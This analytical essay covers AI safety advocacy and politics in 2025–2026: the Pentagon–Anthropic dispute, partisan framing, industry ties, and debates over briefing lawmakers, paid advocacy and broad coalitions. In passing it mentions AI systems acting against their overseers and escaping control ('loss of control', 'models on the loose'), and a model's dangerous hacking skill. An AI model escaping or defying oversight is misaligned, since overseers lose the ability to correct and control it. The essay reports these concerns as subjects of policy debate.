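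Anthropic's experience suggests that keeping a distance from effective altruism offers little protection. In *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (March 2025), the pseudonymous EA Forum user burner2 accused the company of playing down its ties to protect its reputation. In February 2026 the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), it had asked for two exceptions to the military's use of its model Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth responded on 27 February by directing his department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In his announcement, which a forum user reposted in *Department of War*, he accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism and mocked its "defective altruism".

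Hegseth used Anthropic's link to EA to attack the company, but the link probably did not cause his decision to label it a supply chain risk. Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction against the government in March and wrote that the measures did not appear to serve its stated national security interests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Her order, quoted in Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment*, cites Pentagon records that give Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as the reason for the label. In August Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally, Fortune (2026) reported.

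The label also rested on a second statute, which went before an appeals court in Washington. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* gives this as part of the reason the two courts ruled differently. The Washington Examiner reported that the Pentagon argued national security required the label. Either motive, anger at bad press or concern for security, could have led officials to do the same to a company with no history in EA.

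### The Democratic Party

President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", according to Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Angelo's *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had repeatedly condemned AI safeguards as "woke AI".

Soon after the Paris summit, Leicht had argued that AI safety was linked closely enough to the Democrats to suffer Republican retaliation, but lacked the Democratic support for its proposals to become law when the party next won. Republicans saw it as a piece of Biden-era technology regulation. Yet no prominent Democrat had campaigned on AI regulation, and few had objected when Vance disowned the word "safety" in Paris.

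There is good evidence for the first half of that claim. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI along with dozens of Biden's other measures, and Biden's name on the order very likely played a part. Still, the Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute under a new name. Ties to Democrats do not explain why SB 1047 failed, because a Democrat wrote the bill, a Democratic legislature passed it and a Democratic governor vetoed it.

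The second half looks weaker than it did in 2025. On the day of Hegseth's announcement, Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, defended Anthropic's two limits as "commonsense policies" that most Americans support (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, 2026). A senior Democrat was now willing to fight the administration over restrictions on AI, although these restrictions concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than the dangers that SB 1047 addressed.

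Several writers have proposed ways to win over conservatives. Ngo argued in his Boston talk that there are two fears about AI. Some people fear anarchy, in which any terrorist can build a biological weapon, so they want central control, which he thought Democrats found natural. Others fear that a few officials or companies will control everyone else, so they want power spread out, a view he associated with Republicans and Musk. He guessed that most of his audience leaned towards the first camp, while he leaned towards the second and thought a Republican victory would probably be better. He wanted rules with checks and balances strong enough for both sides to trust. One reader replied that the division was too neat, since the American left's campaign to break up the technology giants also opposes concentrated power.

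Leicht rejected a superficial version of this idea, in which advocates "learn to speak Republican" and rename AI safety "AI security". He imagined an advocate, now head of AI security, asking Congress for the same limits on open models that he had requested a year before as head of AI safety. Lawmakers would ask what had changed, and he would need a better answer than that Republicans like the word "security". Leicht thought a new name would help only if advocates first gave up some of their old demands. A reader who agreed suggested that a real change might mean talking less about the harm we might do to others and more about AI as a threat to the state itself, even a potential adversary.

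A commenter on *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of LessWrong posts that called the Trump administration stupid, corrupt and chaotic, said that such insults alienated half the country. Someone else denied that the post had insulted voters. The commenter also suggested a more concrete step than a change of name. If Anthropic had spoken out about evidence of racial bias in leading language models and worked to remove it, the commenter argued, the company would have gained credibility on the right, and conservatives might then have told the Pentagon to back down. But nobody has tried this, and the Pentagon's own records suggest that officials were angered by public criticism, which they might not have excused because of goodwill on another issue.

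### The AI companies

Politicians who suspect AI safety of being a front for the industry can point to some history, which Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer who had been around the community for years, described in an essay in early 2025. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, donated to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, another important donor to the cause, was also an early investor in DeepMind. Open Philanthropy later gave a grant to OpenAI. Landau-Taylor expected the next attempt to backfire too. He argued that if advocates convinced Washington that AI would decide the future and was too dangerous to leave to private companies, the government would develop it for the military instead of stopping it, as it had done with powerful technologies for a century.

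Readers on LessWrong objected to much of this. Several said he had misunderstood why people want to slow AI down, which they said was mostly to gain time for technical research, not for governments to improve. Another wrote that few policy organisations were working towards a pause and that most wanted measures such as transparency and more safety research. One drew the opposite conclusion from the military argument, estimating that the world spent about $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, so a government that cared about both could multiply safety spending many times over but not capabilities spending. A reader with many complaints still found the history broadly accurate.

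The history does not prove that such money brought AI much sooner. An investor in AI companies, answering similar criticism, accepted that it had some force but denied that AI would have come much later without the money, and there is no way to test this. The military forecast has been partly tested, and the result does not favour Landau-Taylor's mechanism. The Pentagon did come to want unrestricted use of a leading model, but under officials who scorned the safety movement, and Anthropic had sold them the model under a $200 million contract.

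By 2026 the worry had shifted from the companies the community had helped start to Anthropic, where many of its members now worked. The first part of *Have we already lost?* sets out "the plan" as the author understood it in 2024. The community would buy time, mainly through companies' promises to stop if their models became too dangerous, and use AI systems to help solve the remaining safety problems. It would also invest heavily in Anthropic, which would do research, pioneer such promises and give safety advocates a say in decisions.

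In the second part, *Have we already lost?* reports that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. In 2024 it had the largest share but not a majority. The author, who helped write the original proposal for these voluntary policies, no longer expects them to hold. OpenAI and DeepMind adopted looser versions, many companies' policies never mention withdrawing a model, and Anthropic has relaxed its own. The author fears that the community does not really exist outside Anthropic, and so has little protection if the company is wrong about safety or lets profit and status cloud its judgement.

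Commenters thought this went too far. One pointed to the many safety organisations other than Anthropic and suggested the author really meant that they were too friendly to Anthropic. Another found the claim plausible for technical work but false for governance, policy and public opinion. A third said outsiders are at a disadvantage in technical work because the most worrying behaviour does not appear in small models and they lack access to the largest ones. In a comment on the first part, a reader called the strategy "the Constellation Plan", after a research centre in Berkeley, and said others had worked to keep different plans going.

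The weakened promises are poor evidence that closeness to Anthropic did the damage. By the author's own account, companies with weaker ties to the community wrote looser policies from the start, which suggests that competition would have weakened the promises anyway. The tie to Anthropic has certainly given opponents an argument to use. The series mentions officials who believe that all of AI safety is Anthropic's attempt at regulatory capture, but it doesn't name a decision that resulted from this belief.

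Ties to an AI company could also do harm by changing what lawmakers hear. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin warns that Anthropic attracts effective altruists by saying the right things, as OpenAI once did with its nonprofit structure. He alleges that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who handles policy, talks about alignment in public but tells officials little more about the risk of extinction than OpenAI's lobbyists do. He tells readers to check this by asking the officials. If the allegation were true, the company with the most safety researchers would be leaving their main concern out of its talks with officials.

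## What advocates said should change

By 2025 many people in the AI safety community agreed that elite advocacy, which meant persuading officials and experts without building public pressure, no longer worked as it had before the Bletchley summit. They disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted to ask for less and wait for a better moment, while others wanted new allies, blunter conversations with lawmakers, more paid advocates or a mass movement.

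### Save political capital

Leicht's advice in February 2025 was mostly about what to avoid. He dismissed a mere change of name and asked advocates which of their 2023 recommendations they were willing to drop. In his view, adding secure data centres and tough export controls had not made the cause less controversial. He also warned against victories that would do more harm than good, such as strict enforcement of Europe's remaining rules, another fight like SB 1047 in California, and alliances of convenience with environmentalists or with industries afraid of automation. He argued that opponents would blame the safety movement for every clumsy clause in a state law, and that a law passed in Texas would hardly affect how superhuman AI turned out.

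A reader on LessWrong welcomed the essay and wrote that "how do we prevent AI from killing us?" was about the least attractive message in politics, because politicians act only once voters want something. Someone replied that preventing AI from killing everyone was still a decent summary of what they cared about. Leicht had asked advocates to give up some demands but had not said which ones, and for many, the demand that did the most political damage was the reason they had become advocates.

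That September, Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would escape its founders' control. Movements need a fixed goal, he wrote, as the campaign for Brexit had, but useful AI policy changes with the technology. A demand to pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would already have been unworkable. Leaders would also struggle to show their followers progress, because nobody can observe a fall in extinction risk as they can a fall in road deaths. He expected such a movement to drift towards whatever angered its members most, such as lost jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies.

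He also feared organisers would spoil the support they already had. In his account, the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws because senators believed the public's anger was genuine. If AI safety funders had been organising that anger, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as fake. He preferred narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, and his model was Encode, the youth organisation that had co-sponsored SB 1047 and later worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

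The Senate vote is awkward evidence for Leicht's case, though, because he credits Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn with voicing the public's anger. So somebody did organise that anger, and the safety community could stay in the background only because others took the lead.

Leicht remained sceptical of both pauses and publicity in 2026. In March, Leicht (2026) called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. A month later, *Seductive Salience* questioned the common belief that AI safety gains when AI becomes a bigger political issue. That summer, in the ChinaTalk interview *how ai becomes a political crisis*, he said the November midterms might still be fairly quiet on AI because politicians in both parties did not yet know what to propose. He expected that once they saw how much voters had cared,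 they would decide they could not face another election having done nothing. According to the programme's outline, he also discussed why a pause would fail but a coordinated slowdown might work. If his forecast is right, 2027 is when advocates should use the political capital he told them to save.

### Ally with unions and the left

Some supporters of SB 1047 took the veto as a reason to seek more allies through a broader bill, since a narrow one had not softened the industry's opposition. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked on X whether people worried about extinction should join "a popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill" that would combine SB 1047 with measures for unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation.

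Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, called this an "unholy alliance". He pointed out that some of the actors who had backed SB 1047 dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. He admitted the alliance could work and might even be the easiest path. But he thought it would turn a community that liked science and technology into another anti-technology campaign. He also feared rules that made businesses file paperwork for every new use of AI.

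Scott Alexander replied that allies do not have to agree on much, and that the United States had worked with some unsavoury socialists to defeat the Nazis. He had assumed that the left would never accept such an alliance. Then the socialist magazines Jacobin and Current Affairs covered the bill sympathetically, although the Jacobin article was by Garrison Lovely, an effective altruist. Alexander guessed that the fight over SB 1047 had weakened the left's suspicion that warnings about AI were advertising for AI companies. He suggested comparing what Ball's side and the socialists each offered and taking the better deal, but he did not say what the socialists would want in return.

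At least part of the left has since become more receptive. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders met Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky at their institute's offices that February. But the article also quotes a former Biden official as saying that many on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". Some of the most useful support in Congress came from the populist right. Blackburn helped defeat the moratorium, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing compulsory tests for loss of control before companies release their most advanced models. A formal alliance with the left would have made such support harder to get.

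### Brief lawmakers directly

The campaign group ControlAI tells lawmakers plainly that advanced AI may cause human extinction. Under its Direct Institutional Plan, staff email lawmakers, brief them in person and then ask each one for a specific public action. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, believes that most politicians have never heard the argument about extinction. He considers persuasion the easiest step because lawmakers also want to stay alive.

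In February 2026 Alfour reported that the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year and that 112 had backed its call for binding regulation. The House of Lords had held two debates in January, on extinction risk from AI and on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Alfour said experts had warned him that these subjects were outside the Overton window, and that the results proved them wrong.

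A critic on LessWrong counted 35 members of the House of Commons among the supporters, about 5% of its 650 seats. The rest sat in the Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic looked up five of the 35 at random and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing on AI or comments on matters such as deepfakes and data centres. Thirty-three MPs had signed a parliamentary motion from early February, and the critic took this as a sign that many of them disliked AI in general and would readily sign something against it. The critic added that the Lords debate several subjects every working day.

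Alfour replied that he had wanted to show that politicians would discuss extinction, not to measure everything the campaign had achieved. The figures support that narrower claim. Up to three quarters of the lawmakers his group briefed became supporters, although lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably more sympathetic than those who don't. Another commenter doubted that signatures would lead to laws that cost companies money. Alfour conceded that the campaign had produced statements but no laws, and said he was trying to build a series of increasingly difficult public commitments.

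The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, supports the method but is less confident that persuasion is easy. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, his summer 2026 essay, cites a well-known study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to roughly the 53rd. The essay concludes that one half-hour meeting with a minister's aide will achieve almost nothing unless other people repeat the message. This fits ControlAI's results well enough, since politicians risk little by signing and so need little persuasion.

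The essay reports one further success, in Canada, where a single ControlAI employee brought together MPs from several parties who signed the group's statement. Parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. As evidence that few others raise the subject, the essay reports that of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 15 used the word "superintelligence" and one used "takeover". A reader pointed out that about 7% raised some concern about loss of control, so the search for exact words had missed many of them. Even so, about ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, sent an international consultation a joint letter that named no specific risk, because they feared officials would stop reading if it did.

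Campaigners who want the public to act may do better not to start with extinction. A technology founder new to the field argued on the EA Forum in 2026 that extinction moves the public less than harms people can see. In March the Social Change Lab, a research group, had tested how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various dangers from AI. On a scale that put environmental damage at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. These results may not apply to legislators, because the trial tested members of the public, who had no power to introduce a bill, and the founder still praised ControlAI's briefings. Other experiments, with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, so campaigners can raise both.

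### Pay for advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy in Washington, argued in a 2025 series of essays that the community had plenty of good proposals but too few people to promote them. *An Activist View of AI Governance* introduces the series. Using websites and LinkedIn profiles, he estimated that the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates worked on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

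Green-Lowe sorted people mainly by job title and divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did. He left out technical researchers, government employees and most professors. He also left out his own ten employees, because he expected them to lose their jobs. If he had counted all ten as advocates, the ratio would have been 3.1 to 1. He did not publish the list of names but offered to show it to people with a good reason to check it. Some researchers lobby part of the time, and after allowing generously for this he still arrived at roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates.

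Green-Lowe explained why the ratio of researchers to advocates matters by comparing researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor can make a thousand builders more productive, but five surveyors cannot help a lone carpenter build many more houses. The comparison assumes that the community already knows which policies to pursue. Green-Lowe thought it did, because he considered audits, stronger liability and whistleblower protection each better than no regulation. Leicht expects the right policies to keep changing, so he has more reason to keep funding researchers.

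Green-Lowe had a direct interest in the conclusion. The first essay was partly an appeal for donations, because most of the large AI safety funders had turned the centre down. The centre ran out of money and closed in 2025. A former employee described its record frankly on the EA Forum. In two years its staff had held 406 meetings with congressional aides, and three offices had accepted its changes to draft bills, but the employee admitted that nobody really knew how much difference it had made. The centre had also hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them, and two members of the founding team had left early.

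Most accounts of the funders' reasoning are second-hand. People familiar with their decisions told the former employee that the funders objected to this particular centre, not to advocacy in general. Funders also worry that a weak group will use up lawmakers' time, turn AI into a partisan issue or help pass bad rules that last for decades. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did support the centre, along with several other advocacy groups.

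Green-Lowe complained that funders had never told him how many meetings or amended bills they expected for $2 million. He sent a draft of this criticism to the five largest institutional funders. Some corrected details, but he thought none of the corrections changed his main point, that the funders judged most applications without written criteria. The lack of written criteria makes it hard for applicants to meet the funders' standards, even if the funders were right to reject the centre.

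The former employee's best guess was that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million funders spent on AI safety each year, though the true share could be several times higher or lower. By comparison, Transformer reports that Leading the Future, the industry's political fund, had declared more than $75 million by the spring of 2026 and claimed to have raised $140 million. The head of CeSIA wants at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three. He acknowledges that he too has an interest, because his think tank does this kind of work.

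### Win a broad public

Transformer argued that safety advocates had kept the public out for years, and that industry lobbyists and populists had filled the gap. It proposed a coalition with people already affected by AI, such as parents, graduates who cannot find work and people living near new data centres. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told the magazine that safety advocates would never match the industry's money and influence unless they allied with such groups. The essay from CeSIA also calls for making inaction politically damaging, but it focuses on the hundred to a thousand people who decide AI policy.

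Leicht objects that the coalition would drop extinction from its demands as soon as another issue drew a bigger crowd. Transformer answered that extinction already came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, so the cause had little to lose. McCoy added that Congress would pass AI laws in any case and that organised groups would decide what was in them. They disagree about whether laws passed for other reasons would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Compulsory testing and incident reports could reduce it, whoever asks for them, but a ban on AI companions for children probably would not. One reader of Transformer objected that losing control of an AI that acts against its overseers is a different problem from losing a job to one.

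Both sides could cite events in San Francisco. A protest against the AI race in March drew at most a couple of hundred people, even though the city is known for its demonstrations. In April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had posted in the online forum of the protest group PauseAI. The group condemned the attack. Transformer concluded that angry people need an organised and peaceful outlet. Leicht had predicted that opponents would use a movement's worst members against everyone in AI safety. His warning fits the case of John Sherman, a broadcaster the Center for AI Safety hired to lead its public outreach. The center parted with him about two weeks later, when clips surfaced in which he had talked of burning down AI laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words.

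It is also unclear whether campaigning on AI gets people to act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a study covering several countries, tested political messages about AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The messages changed people's policy views in the expected direction but made them less likely to take political action. In the Social Change Lab's trial, by contrast, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The trial covered a wider range of harms, which may explain part of the difference.

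### How the strategies fared in 2026

State legislation went better than Leicht had feared. New York adopted a frontier AI law in December 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with one that requires annual independent audits, which California had dropped from SB 53. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously. These results support the case of the advocates who kept working in the states. But Leicht was right to expect a reaction. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

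Public opinion turned sharply against AI, but mostly for reasons other than the risk of extinction. An NBC poll cited by Transformer found that voters viewed AI even more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. In a Gallup poll in May, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their homes. More than 800 local groups in 49 states were campaigning against such projects, while PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February, had drawn about 300 people. When pollsters ask which issues matter most, few people name AI compared with prices, healthcare or immigration, though *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* finds that the issue is rising fast. These figures support both Transformer's view that a large coalition is available and Leicht's view that its members would want other things from it.

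The figures for direct briefing are the most encouraging but also the hardest to interpret. According to the same essay, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by the summer of 2026, up from a handful in early 2023. The author counted only about three who pushed for safety even when it hurt them politically. AI also improved a great deal over the same period, which could explain much of the increase.

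The clearest case of better AI drawing political attention is Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking alarmed governments in the spring of 2026. The head of CeSIA concedes that it may have done more to make politicians aware of cyber risks than every advocacy group combined. But the officials he met rarely extended their concern from hacking to loss of control, and some asked whether it was all hype. He thinks an alarming event changes policy only if someone has explained beforehand what it would mean. When ChinaTalk interviewed Leicht, the host named "models on the loose" as one of several reasons AI felt like a bigger issue than six months before. Better AI can account for much of the attention, whichever strategy advocates had followed, and briefings matter most for what politicians conclude from it.

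Both sides spent heavily on the midterm campaigns. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes the industry's main fund. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that a fund set up by the crypto investor Chris Larsen spent nearly $2 million in support of Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI law. Green-Lowe had wanted the community to buy more political influence, and this was far more money than his centre ever had. But much of it came from an AI company, and the technology critic Molly White told the broadcaster that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". This gave politicians who already suspected AI safety of serving Anthropic's interests another reason to do so.
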